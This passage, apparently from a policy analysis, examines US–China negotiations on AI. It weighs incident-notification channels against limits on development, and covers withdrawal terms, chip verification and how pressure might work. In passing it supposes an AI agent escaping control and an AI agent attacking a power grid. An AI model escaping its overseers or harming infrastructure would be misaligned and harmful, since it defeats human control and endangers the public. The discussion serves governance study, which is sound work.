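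The Soviet Union reacted similarly to the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading.

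Whether an AI limit would preserve the American lead depends on its form. A freeze on all new models would preserve it. A cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model would let China catch up while American companies waited at the cap, so Washington might be the one to call it a trap. Some American officials already think China gained too much from earlier agreements on trade and cyberattacks by claiming to be behind and asking for special treatment.

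### What could Washington promise?

Washington could offer China at least three kinds of promise, which differ in how easily someone could undo them:

| American promise | Who could deliver it | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| To report serious incidents | The president, if companies report to the government | A later president |
| To hold off on new chip restrictions | The president | Congress or a later president |
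| To limit what American companies develop | Probably Congress, if the limit is to last | A later Congress, or a president who leaves the agreement |

The 2024 talks showed how much depends on who is president. The Trump administration let the dialogue lapse, which didn't require breaking the understanding on nuclear weapons. A treaty would be more formal, but a president could still leave it, as Trump left the INF Treaty.

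No agreement is likely to remove this risk, because governments want to be able to leave. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) suggests letting countries leave an AI agreement in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period partly on how quickly companies can build large data centres, so that members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

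Four months' notice of withdrawal would give China less protection against the United States. Finke assumes American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States left an agreement with that lead, China wouldn't have time to catch up in four months.

Washington would need reassurance too. A Chinese government that wanted to abandon an agreement wouldn't face an opposition party or a free press at home, and it might leave without announcing it.

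### Why AI is harder to limit than missiles

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch a missile being destroyed and know that it was gone. The treaty also left the civilian economy almost untouched, since nobody used SS-20s to run factories. A limit on AI would differ in several ways:

- Companies use the same models and chips for ordinary business that an army might use for planning or hacking. A strict limit would therefore cost both countries much more than the missiles did.
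- A trained model is a set of files. A laboratory could delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy somewhere else.
- The technology changes while diplomats negotiate. Finke notes that models would keep improving under a ceiling on computing power, because developers find better methods and data. If such improvements doubled what developers could do with the same computing power every year, to take an invented rate, a ceiling would allow the equivalent of eight times as much after three years.
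- Private companies do much of the work, so each government would have to control its own firms before it could keep its word.

Large data centres are easier to find than software, so many verification proposals focus on chips. But counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. To check that, a government would have to let its rival learn something about its most valuable laboratories.

Hatz cites research by Jeffrey Ding on how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies required close cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI could pose the same problem, since testing a model for dangerous abilities can also reveal what it can do.

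### Warnings need less trust than limits

A country that warns its rival about an escaped AI agent gives up little, while a country that stops training more powerful models may fall behind if the other cheats:

| | Incident notification | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|
| What each side gives up | Some secrecy, and perhaps some pride | Possible military and economic gains |
| What happens if the other cheats | A warning comes late or not at all | The other side may gain a lasting lead |
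| What they need to verify | Little in advance, though victims may detect some incidents themselves | What computing power each side has and how it uses it |
| What a partial agreement is worth | Something, since even a few warnings help | Perhaps very little, if development moves to whatever the agreement leaves out |

Notification still requires some trust. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid, Washington would say it was an accident, but it might say the same after a deliberate attack. A warning would be more convincing if it arrived before China had noticed the attack and included technical details that helped stop it. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend partly on how well the two sides protect such information.

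Exchanging methods for testing new models falls somewhere in between. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the talks next address what developers must do before they release a system. The governments could agree on a list of required tests without sharing the results. Withholding the results would make cheating easier, but a developer that skipped the tests would mostly endanger its own country first.

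### Could more pressure help?

Threatening China with new chip restrictions would add little to talks on warnings, which both governments already want, and could put those talks at risk. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. It still reached the understanding with Biden on AI and nuclear weapons four months later, so a dispute in one area needn't end talks in another. But the AI dialogue now takes place within the trade consultations, and either government might be tempted to suspend it in a dispute over tariffs. That would cut off contact when the two countries were most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

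Pressure might matter more in talks about limits on development, because China would be giving up something valuable. Suppose such a limit would do China 6 units of harm. If China refuses, the United States will certainly impose new chip restrictions that do it 5 units of harm. If China accepts, the United States promises to hold off and to put an equal limit on American companies, which is worth another 5 units to China. If China fully trusts both promises, the benefit of accepting is 10 units, which outweighs the harm of 6. If it thinks each promise has only an even chance of being kept, the expected benefit falls to 5 and it refuses.

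Washington could then threaten restrictions worth more than 7, provided the bigger threat didn't make China more suspicious. Or it could let China verify the limit on American companies. If that raised China's confidence in the limit to 80%, China would gain 6.5 by accepting, and the original threat would be enough.

These figures are invented, and American companies and Congress would resist such inspections. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that US–China relations allow. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, a bigger threat over chips would probably make China more determined to catch up before accepting any limit.
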